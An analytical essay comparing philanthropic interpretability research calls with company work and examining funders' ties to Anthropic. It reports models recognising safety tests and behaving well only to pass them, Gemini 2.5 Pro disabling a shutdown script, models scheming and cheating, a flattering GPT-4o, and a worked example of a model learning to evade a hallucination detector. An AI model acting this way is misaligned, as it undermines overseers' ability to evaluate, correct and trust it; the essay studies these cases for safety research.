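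The 2021 call is awkward to compare with company research, because Chris Olah, a founder of Anthropic, wrote it. *Interpretability* (Bergal and Beckstead, 2021), published for Open Philanthropy that October, credits the text to Olah, who was by then at Anthropic. Open Philanthropy was offering to pay outsiders to help with an agenda that he would have pursued anyway. Anthropic's later work on the same questions therefore doesn't show that a company took up a philanthropist's ideas, or that the two organisations reached the same view separately.

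Olah wanted researchers to turn trained networks into algorithms that people could read, so that auditors could find dangers nobody had thought to test for. He required a method to work on widely used networks, reveal algorithms that researchers had not expected, and have a plausible path to explaining a whole network. Most probes would not have met these conditions, because they find only what a researcher looks for. He preferred a rigorous account of a small part of a network to a looser one of the whole.

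Five questions about language models interested him most:

- What controls whether a model makes true or false statements?
- How far does it represent social interaction and the beliefs and emotions of the people in a conversation?
- Does it deliberately deceive users?
- What happens inside it when it learns a new task from examples in a prompt?
- How does it store facts?

He also proposed finding more features and circuits, dealing with neurons that respond to several unrelated things, and scaling the work up to larger models. The largest circuit anyone had explained had about 50,000 weights, while GPT-3 had 175 billion, about 3.5 million times as many.

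The long-term goal was to understand one modern network completely. Olah suggested that someone would have done so if they could explain every neuron in terms of the layer before it, explain every weight, or rebuild the network by hand from the theory alone. By his count, researchers understood about 30 per cent of the neurons in the image network InceptionV1, far more than in any other model.

In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021), Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped pioneer training models from human feedback, described an early attempt to rebuild part of a neural network by hand. When the researchers switched off a set of neurons that detect curves, the network's accuracy fell by 3.3 per cent, and a handwritten replacement recovered half the loss. Christiano thought the sample was small enough that some of the effect could be noise, and suggested that a newcomer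 could usefully finish this work before trying anything larger.

### The 2025 call

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* says the organization drew up the later list with its technical advisers. The list covered 21 areas, most of them outside interpretability.

| Group | Favourites | Other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking systems to test them | Inputs that make models pursue forbidden goals; safeguards against models that attempt sabotage; hidden triggers and other stress tests; alternatives to training on known attacks | Removing dangerous knowledge |
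| Sophisticated misbehaviour | Pretending to share the developers' aims; hidden meanings in written reasoning | Models' lasting values and preferences; concealing dangerous abilities; tricking human raters |
| Model transparency | Practical uses of model internals | Probes for monitoring; finding features; toy models; benchmarks; putting more reasoning into words; more transparent architectures (high bar) |
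| Trust from first principles | Using internals to estimate how often a model will misbehave in rare cases | Theory of how models generalise |
| Other approaches | None | Clearer thinking about the risks (high bar); new ideas for superintelligence |

Open Philanthropy's aims had changed since 2021. It no longer required projects to have a route to full understanding, and it was happy to fund "useful kludges" as well as new theory. Its one favourite area under model transparency was practical uses of model internals. Applicants who proposed probes had to compare them with strong alternatives, such as retraining the model itself to spot bad behaviour.

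Open Philanthropy still asked for some basic science. It wanted researchers to look for features that are not directions in activation space, and to try splitting up a model's weights as Apollo Research had done. It also wanted them to fully reverse-engineer more small networks, because the field was relying heavily on the one from Neel Nanda's grokking study.

The call had no general rule against funding what companies would do anyway, but applicants working on putting reasoning into words had to go further than "commercial researchers are already incentivized to do". The aim in that area was to train a model that can do very little without writing out its steps but reasons well when it does, so that people can read most of its reasoning.

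### Anthropic turns to audits

Anthropic worked on Olah's agenda more thoroughly than anyone else. It funded its own work on attribution graphs, which trace circuits in a commercial model and so directly address the problem of scale. Its list of papers also includes two from October 2025, one presenting evidence that models can introspect on their internal states and the other studying the geometric patterns a model uses in a counting task.

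By then Anthropic was also using interpretability to check models before release. When it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the Google DeepMind team's account of its change of approach, describes how Anthropic's researchers got round this with a steering vector, a direction they add to or subtract from a model's activations.

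To make one, researchers record the activations a on two contrasting prompts, here one that suggests a test and one that doesn't, and take the difference:

v = a(test) − a(no test)

They then run the model on the safety tests while subtracting the vector v from its activations a, which gives a − cv, where c sets the strength. With the signal that it was in a test weakened, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time, up from zero. Some of the 8 per cent may have been a side effect, because subtracting a direction can also disturb a model in other ways, but the original rate of zero was clearly misleading. Sparse autoencoders did no better here than a vector from a single pair of prompts.

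In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team had "shifted substantially" over the previous year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into parts. It now concentrates on catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. It still does basic research on how models think and how training generalises.

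The Jacobian lens, one of the newer tools, reads concepts from a model's middle layers. A Jacobian is a table of numbers showing how a small change in one set of values would alter another. Researchers calculate many of these inside the model, average them, and use the average to translate a layer's activations into words. An improved version from Anthropic's fellowship programme for outsiders sorts the activations into groups and mostly discards those that give poor translations. The fellow who led the project released the code, and Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration on an open-weight model. The lens explains much less than a circuit, but it is useful for finding out which concepts were active in a model when it broke a rule.

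### Google DeepMind gives up on full understanding

Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier. It was disappointed with the progress of ambitious reverse-engineering, including its own. Most existing methods worked poorly on large models that reason at length and act over many steps. Those models had also started to scheme, cheat and recognise when they were being tested, so researchers could study such behaviour directly instead of preparing for it with small models.

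The team was especially critical of its own work on sparse autoencoders in 2024. It had measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reproduced activations using few active features, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable. Practical tests were more informative. The researchers had expected a classifier built from a few autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar data better, but it mostly didn't. They still consider autoencoders good at finding things nobody was looking for, such as features that show whether a model recognises a person or place.

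Under the new approach, researchers need a task on which they can measure their progress, and they try the simplest methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. This looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

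This was a good investigation, but it didn't involve looking inside the network. The team acknowledges that its new programme is broader than mechanistic interpretability. Anyone judging by the size of such teams will therefore increasingly overestimate how much interpretability work companies pay for.

Important discoveries often come from curiosity, which is a reason to doubt the new approach. Darwin could hardly have said in advance how understanding evolution would be useful, and a funder who wanted results within ten years might have turned him away. DeepMind's team leaves room for curiosity but aims to see promising signs within about two weeks. The team argues that work with regular feedback makes faster progress even towards distant goals, and that advanced AI may arrive within two to five years. Its approach seems reasonable for one team with a safety mission, but much less so for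 a whole field. The team calls ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several and doesn't want everyone to stop working on it.

Nanda is more pessimistic about the original goal. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, says Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of interpretability is probably dead and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

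### OpenAI tries building readable models

OpenAI's interpretability team took a different approach with its sparse language models of November 2025, in which most weights are set to zero. This work takes up a question from Olah's call about whether sparser weights would make neurons easier to understand.

A sparse model is less capable than an ordinary one of similar size, and OpenAI's researchers struggled to keep the models readable as they grew. DeepMind's team sees no sign that such models will become efficient enough to use at the frontier. Open Philanthropy was sceptical too, since new architectures were one of only two areas where it set a high bar for funding in 2025. OpenAI was paying for research that was unlikely to succeed and that Open Philanthropy was reluctant to fund.

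### Goodfire's products and scientific work

Goodfire's customers have two main uses for interpretability. Companies that build models want to find and fix faults in them, while scientists want to know what their models have learned.

Suppose a network trained on medical scans predicts a disease better than doctors do. It may have found a previously unknown sign of the disease, or it may be recognising the scanner used by a hospital with many sick patients. Researchers can tell which by identifying the pattern behind the predictions, and they may learn some biology as well. Goodfire has done this kind of work with the Arc Institute's DNA models, according to *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Sequoia Capital's interview with Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho. *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, notes on a podcast with two Goodfire employees, also mentions medical imaging,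 materials and early work on biomarkers, which are measurable signs of disease.

Neither of Open Philanthropy's calls asked for any of this, but it might still help safety researchers. Biologists can check a proposed biomarker in patients, while nobody has an equally good way to check a claim that a chatbot is deceiving its users. If a method repeatedly produces correct predictions about disease, researchers have some reason to trust it elsewhere.

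Goodfire's larger ambition is what it calls intentional design. Developers now mostly choose data and rewards, train the model and see what comes out. The company wants experts to give a model goals and constraints more directly, using knowledge of its internals to guide training. Two of Goodfire's founders, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath, describe an early demonstration in *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Probes use the model's activations to detect likely hallucinations, which are false statements the model makes up, and reinforcement learning uses the probes' readings to train the model to produce fewer.

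Goodfire's work with Ai2's preference data applies the same idea at an earlier stage, before the training begins.

### The danger of training against a detector

Using a probe to guide training may make the probe unreliable. Christiano wrote in 2021 that if developers train a model not to appear to have certain thoughts, "gradient descent will find a way to hide those thoughts". Gradient descent is the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, step by step, to improve its score.

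Suppose a human grader scores a model's answers to hard questions, and the developers subtract a hallucination detector's reading from the score. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the model has three options.

| What the model does | Grader's score | Detector's reading | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes up an answer | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Admits that it doesn't know | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
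| Makes up an answer that the detector misses | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The developers want the model to become honest, but training favours evading the detector if the model can find a way to do so. They would also lose their warning system, because the detector would give a low reading in either case.

Goodfire argues in the podcast that developers should shape training so that good behaviour is the easiest way to a high score, instead of using a detector to discourage something that the rest of training rewards. If the grader in the example gave made-up answers only 0.5, the three rewards would be −0.4, 0.6 and 0.4, and the model would score highest by admitting ignorance.

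This works only if the grader can recognise made-up answers fairly often, though a grader who always could would make the detector unnecessary. As a further safeguard, developers can run the detector on an unchanged copy of the model, so that training can't alter the activations it reads, although the model being trained might still learn to word made-up answers so that the detector misses them. They can also keep a second detector out of training and use it to check the first.

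Training a model against a detector is relatively safe for hallucinations, because anyone can check the facts afterwards and see whether the model has improved or just become harder to catch. No similar check exists for whether a model secretly has harmful aims, so success with hallucinations is weak evidence that the method would be safe for deception, the problem that most worried Open Philanthropy. Changing the training data instead avoids much of the difficulty, because no detector scores the model while it learns.

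Some donors are open to shaping models through their internals. Open Philanthropy's favourites in 2025 included latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations during training to make its good behaviour more robust. Christiano himself thought that many uses of interpretability in training would put little pressure on a model to hide anything.

### Cammarata's case for readable neurons

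In his call, Olah asked whether larger networks have fewer muddled neurons, and whether developers could train networks to have fewer. Nick Cammarata answers both questions for one kind of image network in a 2026 essay for Goodfire. He trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range in size and found all of them broadly readable. A small version might have one neuron for cars in general, while a large one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. He calls the result the first substantial network he feels he mostly understands.

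Cammarata also takes back some of his own evidence. In 2019 he and Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, apparently to save space, and it became the original example of superposition. The theory requires a later neuron to recover the car feature from that combination, but Cammarata now says that none does and that he knows of no second published example.

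His explanation for language models is that neurons grow like branches. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

From preliminary checks of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In 2023 an OpenAI project that he started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. The two efforts used different models and tools, so part of the increase comes from the change in measurement. Cammarata warns that the 90 per cent figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single job.

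Nanda finds the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. Cammarata concedes there that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. The second point is a large concession, because Olah's tests required an account of how neurons work together as well as a label for each.

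*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a pseudonymous, otherwise complimentary reply, raises a further objection. It notes that researchers took up mechanistic interpretability because models behave unexpectedly in new situations. But researchers describe a neuron by looking at text that activates it, so a tidy description may fail on text unlike anything they tried. The reply also notes that nobody outside the labs knows how well the results apply to models with secret architectures.

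### Question by question

The table compares the main items in both calls with what companies have done. "Altered" means companies studied the subject but changed the aim, usually from explaining a behaviour to detecting or controlling it.

| What Open Philanthropy asked for | What companies did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **2021 call** | | |
| What makes statements true or false | Features for familiar people and places (Google DeepMind); hallucination probes (Goodfire) | Altered |
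| Social interaction and mental states | Awareness of being tested, introspection, features for desperation (Anthropic) | Altered |
| Deliberate deception | Audits and investigations (Anthropic, Google DeepMind) | Pursued |
| Learning from examples in a prompt | Induction heads (Anthropic); important questions still open in 2025 | Pursued early |
| How models store facts | Universities did the best-known work, including ROME | Mostly left to others |
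| Circuits in larger models | Attribution graphs (Anthropic) | Pursued |
| Neurons with several meanings | Autoencoders (all three labs); sparse weights (OpenAI); re-examined neurons (Goodfire) | Pursued |
| One network fully understood | Near-full account of an image network (Goodfire); a lower priority at Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Altered |
| **2025 call** | | |
| Practical uses of internals | Main focus at Anthropic and Google DeepMind; Goodfire's business | Pursued |
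| Probes for monitoring | Probes for harmful requests (Google DeepMind); monitoring of activations (Anthropic) | Pursued |
| New ways of finding features | Jacobian lens (Anthropic); parameter decomposition and neurons (Goodfire) | Pursued |
| Toy models | Important early work at Anthropic; Google DeepMind now wants a special reason for them | Mostly left to others |
| Benchmarks for interpretability | The hidden-goal game (Anthropic) is the nearest thing | Mostly left to others |
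| Putting more reasoning into words | Newer models do more reasoning silently | Left to others |
| More transparent architectures | Sparse models (OpenAI) | Pursued |

Companies pursued eight of the fifteen items, altered three and mostly left four to others. Company research is least likely to have made grants for those four unnecessary. Three of the four, on facts, toy models and benchmarks, are inexpensive and need no access to private models, which may be why companies could leave them to universities and non-profits.

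The count leaves out timing. Companies began serious work on practical uses only after Open Philanthropy had favoured them in its February 2025 call for proposals, but there is no sign that the call influenced the companies. Everyone had probably seen the same disappointing results with autoencoders and the same new kinds of misbehaviour in models.

### Do commercial and safety aims coincide?

In his 2025 essay, Dario Amodei argued that interpretability would be good for both safety and business. He urged competitors to invest in it too and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in its models by 2027.

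Much of the table fits this view. Customers dislike hallucinations, and no company wants its model to help someone build a weapon. AI agents that attack real systems are also bad for business, and Lindsey lists such incidents among the reasons for Anthropic's new priorities. But companies have already seen these problems. Olah's call was about problems nobody had thought to test for, and a company can't easily tell what research on those is worth until something goes wrong.

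The aims of companies and philanthropy have diverged on written reasoning. For a while the market seemed to favour what Open Philanthropy wanted, because models that wrote out long chains of reasoning did better on hard problems. Then models such as OpenAI's Astra got better at reasoning without writing out their steps. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better at this than earlier Claude models. A model that needs fewer words is usually quicker and cheaper to run, so a company that limited this ability for safety would put itself at a disadvantage.

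Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood complained in January 2026 that interpretability's goals had shifted without the field acknowledging it. The complaint was unfair to Google DeepMind, which had explained its change at length the month before. It was fairer to Anthropic, whose team didn't set out its new priorities until December 2026, after moving towards them for about a year. Open Philanthropy's own goals had also changed a lot between its two calls. Unacknowledged changes matter to donors, who may decide not to fund ambitious research because they believe a company is doing it. For most of 2026, a donor who relied on Anthropic's published aims would have overestimated how much of its team was still trying to understand models completely.

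## Outside tests of the companies' claims

A company gains recruits and attention by publishing a promising interpretability method, but it gains much less by paying someone to look for the method's faults. Outsiders have still tested several of the companies' claims, mostly about sparse autoencoders, and safety donors paid for some of these tests. But much of the donors' money now depends on Anthropic's share price, so critics doubt that the people these donors fund can judge the company fairly.

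### Autoencoders against simpler methods

When Anthropic amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature, it showed that one feature can change what a model talks about, but not whether an ordinary instruction would have worked better. At Stanford University, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *AxBench*, using Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models and the Gemma Scope autoencoders. For each layer they studied, they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's feature labels and had a language model write passages with and without each concept.

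In the first test, each method had to detect a concept. The score is the chance that the method ranks a passage with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. In the second test, each method had to make the model work the concept into its answers to ordinary requests. A language model graded every answer 0, 1 or 2 for using the concept (c), following the request (r) and fluency (f). The overall score was

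3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

An answer graded 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. If any of the three grades is zero, the overall score is zero, so a model gets no credit for writing about baseball if it ignores the question.

| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of retraining | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the Stanford team's new method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
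| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not applicable |

Autoencoders did badly at both detection and steering. Poor labels explain much of the trouble with detection, because the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when the researchers used examples to choose the feature. But counting words scored 0.914, so this test is weak evidence of how well any method helps people understand a model. The steering result is harder to dismiss, since choosing features by example didn't improve it.

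Open Philanthropy paid for part of this work and had separately funded one of the researchers, Atticus Geiger. The Stanford team also had a method of its own to promote. Google DeepMind does not seem to have objected to the work. Neel Nanda, whose team made Gemma Scope, advised the researchers on choosing features.

A later Danish study partly supported the autoencoders. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced Neuronpedia's labels with the tags people put on their posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to physics. They looked for features active mainly in posts with a particular tag and kept the 50 best matches. With labels from several of the forums, steering worked about as well as LoRA, but not as well as a plain instruction.

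Wu and colleagues started with a list of concepts and tested how well an autoencoder could handle them, while Jørgensen and Hansen started with the features and kept those that closely matched a tag. Jørgensen and Hansen's result shows that some features do what their labels suggest, but someone who needs to control a particular behaviour may find no such feature for it. Funding for this defence came from the Danish National Research Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a philanthropy with no special interest in AI safety.

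### Autoencoders as an aid to probes

Autoencoders had a better chance of proving useful in probes. If an autoencoder separates activations into meaningful features, a probe that uses those features should need fewer examples and make fewer silly mistakes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 sets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether an athlete played basketball.

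They made the task hard in four ways. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, gave up to half the examples the wrong label, or tested the probe on unfamiliar material, such as text in another language. For the first two, they imagined a researcher who picks whichever ordinary method does best on one part of the data and then tests it on another part. They then let the researcher choose from autoencoder probes as well and checked whether the final score improved. Testing on separate data stops a method from looking good just because someone tried many versions and reported the luckiest.

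Adding autoencoders made no meaningful difference on average. With plenty of clean data, the imaginary researcher chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. In direct comparisons using wrong labels or unfamiliar material, standard probes usually did better than autoencoder probes.

This was only partly an outside test. Three of the five researchers were at MIT, but the other two, Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, had helped make Gemma Scope at Google DeepMind. They had hoped the autoencoders would help. A month after the paper appeared, DeepMind announced that it would put less effort into them.

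### What a good score can hide

Researchers usually judge an autoencoder by how closely it reproduces activations and how easily people or language models can describe its features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues asked whether an autoencoder could score well on such tests without finding the real features.

They first made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were common and others very rare, as in real models. They tried four leading designs, and each accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent.

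Conjecture's artificial test in 2022 had been far more successful, but it used only twice as many features as dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 times as many features as dimensions, which is closer to what researchers now assume about language models. However, the features in the Korznikov test pointed in random directions, and a real model may arrange its features in ways that make them easier to find.

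The team then trained autoencoders on real models while keeping part of each autoencoder random. On one measure of how well a description predicts when a feature is active, the partly random versions scored 0.87 and the normal ones 0.90. The two kinds also scored similarly at picking out concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and at precisely changing what a model says about something (0.73 against 0.72).

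These results are less damning than they sound, because one of the three partly random versions could still learn a good deal. Each of its directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. That still allows a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature at right angles to the starting point, far more than chance would give. This version's scores may therefore partly reflect real learning. Even so, anyone who cites a high score as proof that an autoencoder has found a model's concepts now has to explain why a partly random one scores almost as well.

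*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) raises a similar problem. The study found that automatic scoring did not distinguish autoencoders trained on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, from autoencoders trained on trained models. The criticism applies to donors' grantees as well as companies. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, relied on automatic scoring in their grant-funded study.

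The field had a precedent for such checks. AI Frontiers' critical essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a study in which saliency maps barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values.

A critic doesn't need a large grant to do this kind of work. Korznikov and colleagues, at HSE University and other Russian institutions, trained each autoencoder in about 12 hours on a single graphics processor. Google's free models and autoencoders also made most of these tests possible.

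None of the tests examined the autoencoders that Anthropic trained on Claude. Outsiders have shown that the method has serious weaknesses, but they can't rule out that Anthropic's versions are better. Anthropic still called autoencoders a valuable tool in June 2026, four months after the Russian study.

### When companies publish their own failures

Google DeepMind had reported awkward results before 2025. According to AI Frontiers, its researchers spent months in 2023 looking for the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that performed one particular task. They found a plausible group, but it worked less well when they slightly changed the format of the questions. In 2025, DeepMind found that a simple baseline detected harmful intent in users' messages better than autoencoders did. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 Anthropic study among those showing that stronger steering with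 features makes a model less capable.

Companies have worked with critics too. In August 2025 Goodfire and Anthropic held a meeting on the next five years of interpretability. Potts, one of the researchers behind the Stanford test, wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) for the meeting. He wrote that the field "has not really come close" to making AI safer. His example was a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. As far as the public knows, OpenAI found and fixed the fault by studying the model's behaviour and training, without looking at its internals. Potts thinks interpretability may yet help with safety, but advised the field to look for other uses as well.

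So companies check their own methods too. Their researchers can admit that one tool has failed and move to another, and doing so often improves their reputations. Admitting that a product may be unsafe is riskier for the company, because customers and regulators will notice. Outsiders also can't tell how many bad results a company doesn't publish.

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report shows how outside money can help with this harder kind of judgement. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic wasn't paying for the review, so METR could criticise the report without risking a fee. METR still depended on Anthropic for evidence, some of which the public version of the report left out.

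### The charge against the funders

Bass (2026), in a hostile post on X, disputes that METR's money comes from outside the AI companies and says METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". Bass claims that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's Good Ventures Foundation holds Anthropic shares whose value rose from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. Bass also claims that the foundation funds most of the organisations that warn about AI or assess it, including METR's funders, and argues that none of them can judge Anthropic fairly because all would suffer if it failed.

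Some of this is true. Moskovitz was among Anthropic's first investors and sat in on its board meetings without a vote. He and Tuna moved their shares to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally, according to the New York Times article quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026). Their spokesman would not name the nonprofit. If it is Good Ventures Foundation, the couple could easily say so, because American private foundations must publish tax returns that list their investments.

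The foundation has another link to Anthropic through a board member. Good Ventures' *Governance* lists three members: Tuna, Moskovitz and Divesh Makan, a partner at the investment firm ICONIQ Capital. ICONIQ led one of Anthropic's 2025 investment rounds, and Makan praised the company on the firm's behalf in Anthropic's announcement.

People have also moved from Open Philanthropy, the main funder, to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, now works at Anthropic and led the latest revision of its safety policy. Joe Carlsmith, who led a research team at Open Philanthropy, left to help design Claude's character, as he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). Anthropic's Dario Amodei was once a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, according to *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*,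 a list of such connections on the Effective Altruism Forum.

If Bass's figure is right, a 10 per cent fall in Anthropic's shares would cost the nonprofit about $770 million. That is more than the roughly $580 million Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety when Associated Press' *Billionaire Cari Tuna* (2025) appeared. Such sums can matter even if nobody gives improper orders. A grantmaker might find reasons to prefer an applicant who gets on well with Anthropic, and an applicant might drop a hostile project before anyone asked.

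But Bass goes too far in calling this a payroll. A donor who owns shares in a company is not the company, and METR refuses money from AI companies. Bass also doesn't show that the shares changed any of METR's conclusions. METR published its criticism about a month before Anthropic's shares began trading, which suggests METR wasn't trying to favour the company.

Open Philanthropy had likewise helped pay for the Stanford test, which showed poor results for a method that Anthropic had done more than anyone to promote. Moskovitz himself told the New York Times that Anthropic and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing".

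### What the share listing changes

Anthropic's listing valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The company has pledged 5 per cent of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders have each pledged 80 per cent of their own. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published early in 2026, cites an estimate that each co-founder owned about 1.8 per cent of the company. If they still owned that much at the listing, the seven pledges would be worth about $150 billion, four times their value in February, though new shares issued since then will have reduced the total somewhat.

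One of the seven is Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research. On these figures, Olah's pledge alone is worth more than $20 billion, over 3,000 times what philanthropists spent on interpretability in 2024. There is no sign that Olah plans to spend it on the field, but a young researcher who wants to test Anthropic's methods may now wonder whether Olah will one day be an important donor.

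The money may also run short when it is most needed. Stan argues that the budget for independent scrutiny now rises and falls with the value of the companies being examined. If an accident showed that Anthropic's safety claims were wrong, its shares would probably fall, and donors who still held them would have less to spend on finding out why. Donors can avoid this by selling early and investing elsewhere, which would also weaken the charge of bias. In ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*, some other philanthropic investors in Anthropic said they would sell if the company failed to live up to its values, but the price might already have fallen by then.

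### How well the safeguards work

Rules about donations are the most direct safeguard. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and that in practice it is usually stricter. Anthropic's own policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Other groups are less strict. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the older safety research group MIRI have published no policy on gifts from those companies' employees.

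Such rules work best when money goes directly from donor to recipient. Coefficient Giving now invites people who give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds, including one for AI safety. If an Anthropic employee gives to that fund and the fund supports a reviewer, the reviewer may not know who gave the money. Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for possible reviewers.

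More donors would help. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a centre that studies philanthropy, that Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million from other donors in 2025, but the Associated Press reported that such money had mostly gone to global health. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it provides a large share of AI safety funding and has asked others to correct its blind spots. Berger, its chief executive, says in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". That would be easier to believe if AI safety had several funders of similar size with no Anthropic shares.

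For tests of interpretability methods, open publication protects readers better than any of these rules. Wu and colleagues released their data and code, so two researchers in Denmark could challenge their conclusions without asking Stanford, Google or Open Philanthropy for anything. A biased funder could still influence which tests researchers run, but it would struggle to protect a false result for long. Embedded assessments lack this protection because nobody else outside the company can examine the same records. Readers have to trust the assessor, so they have much more reason to ask who funds the assessment.
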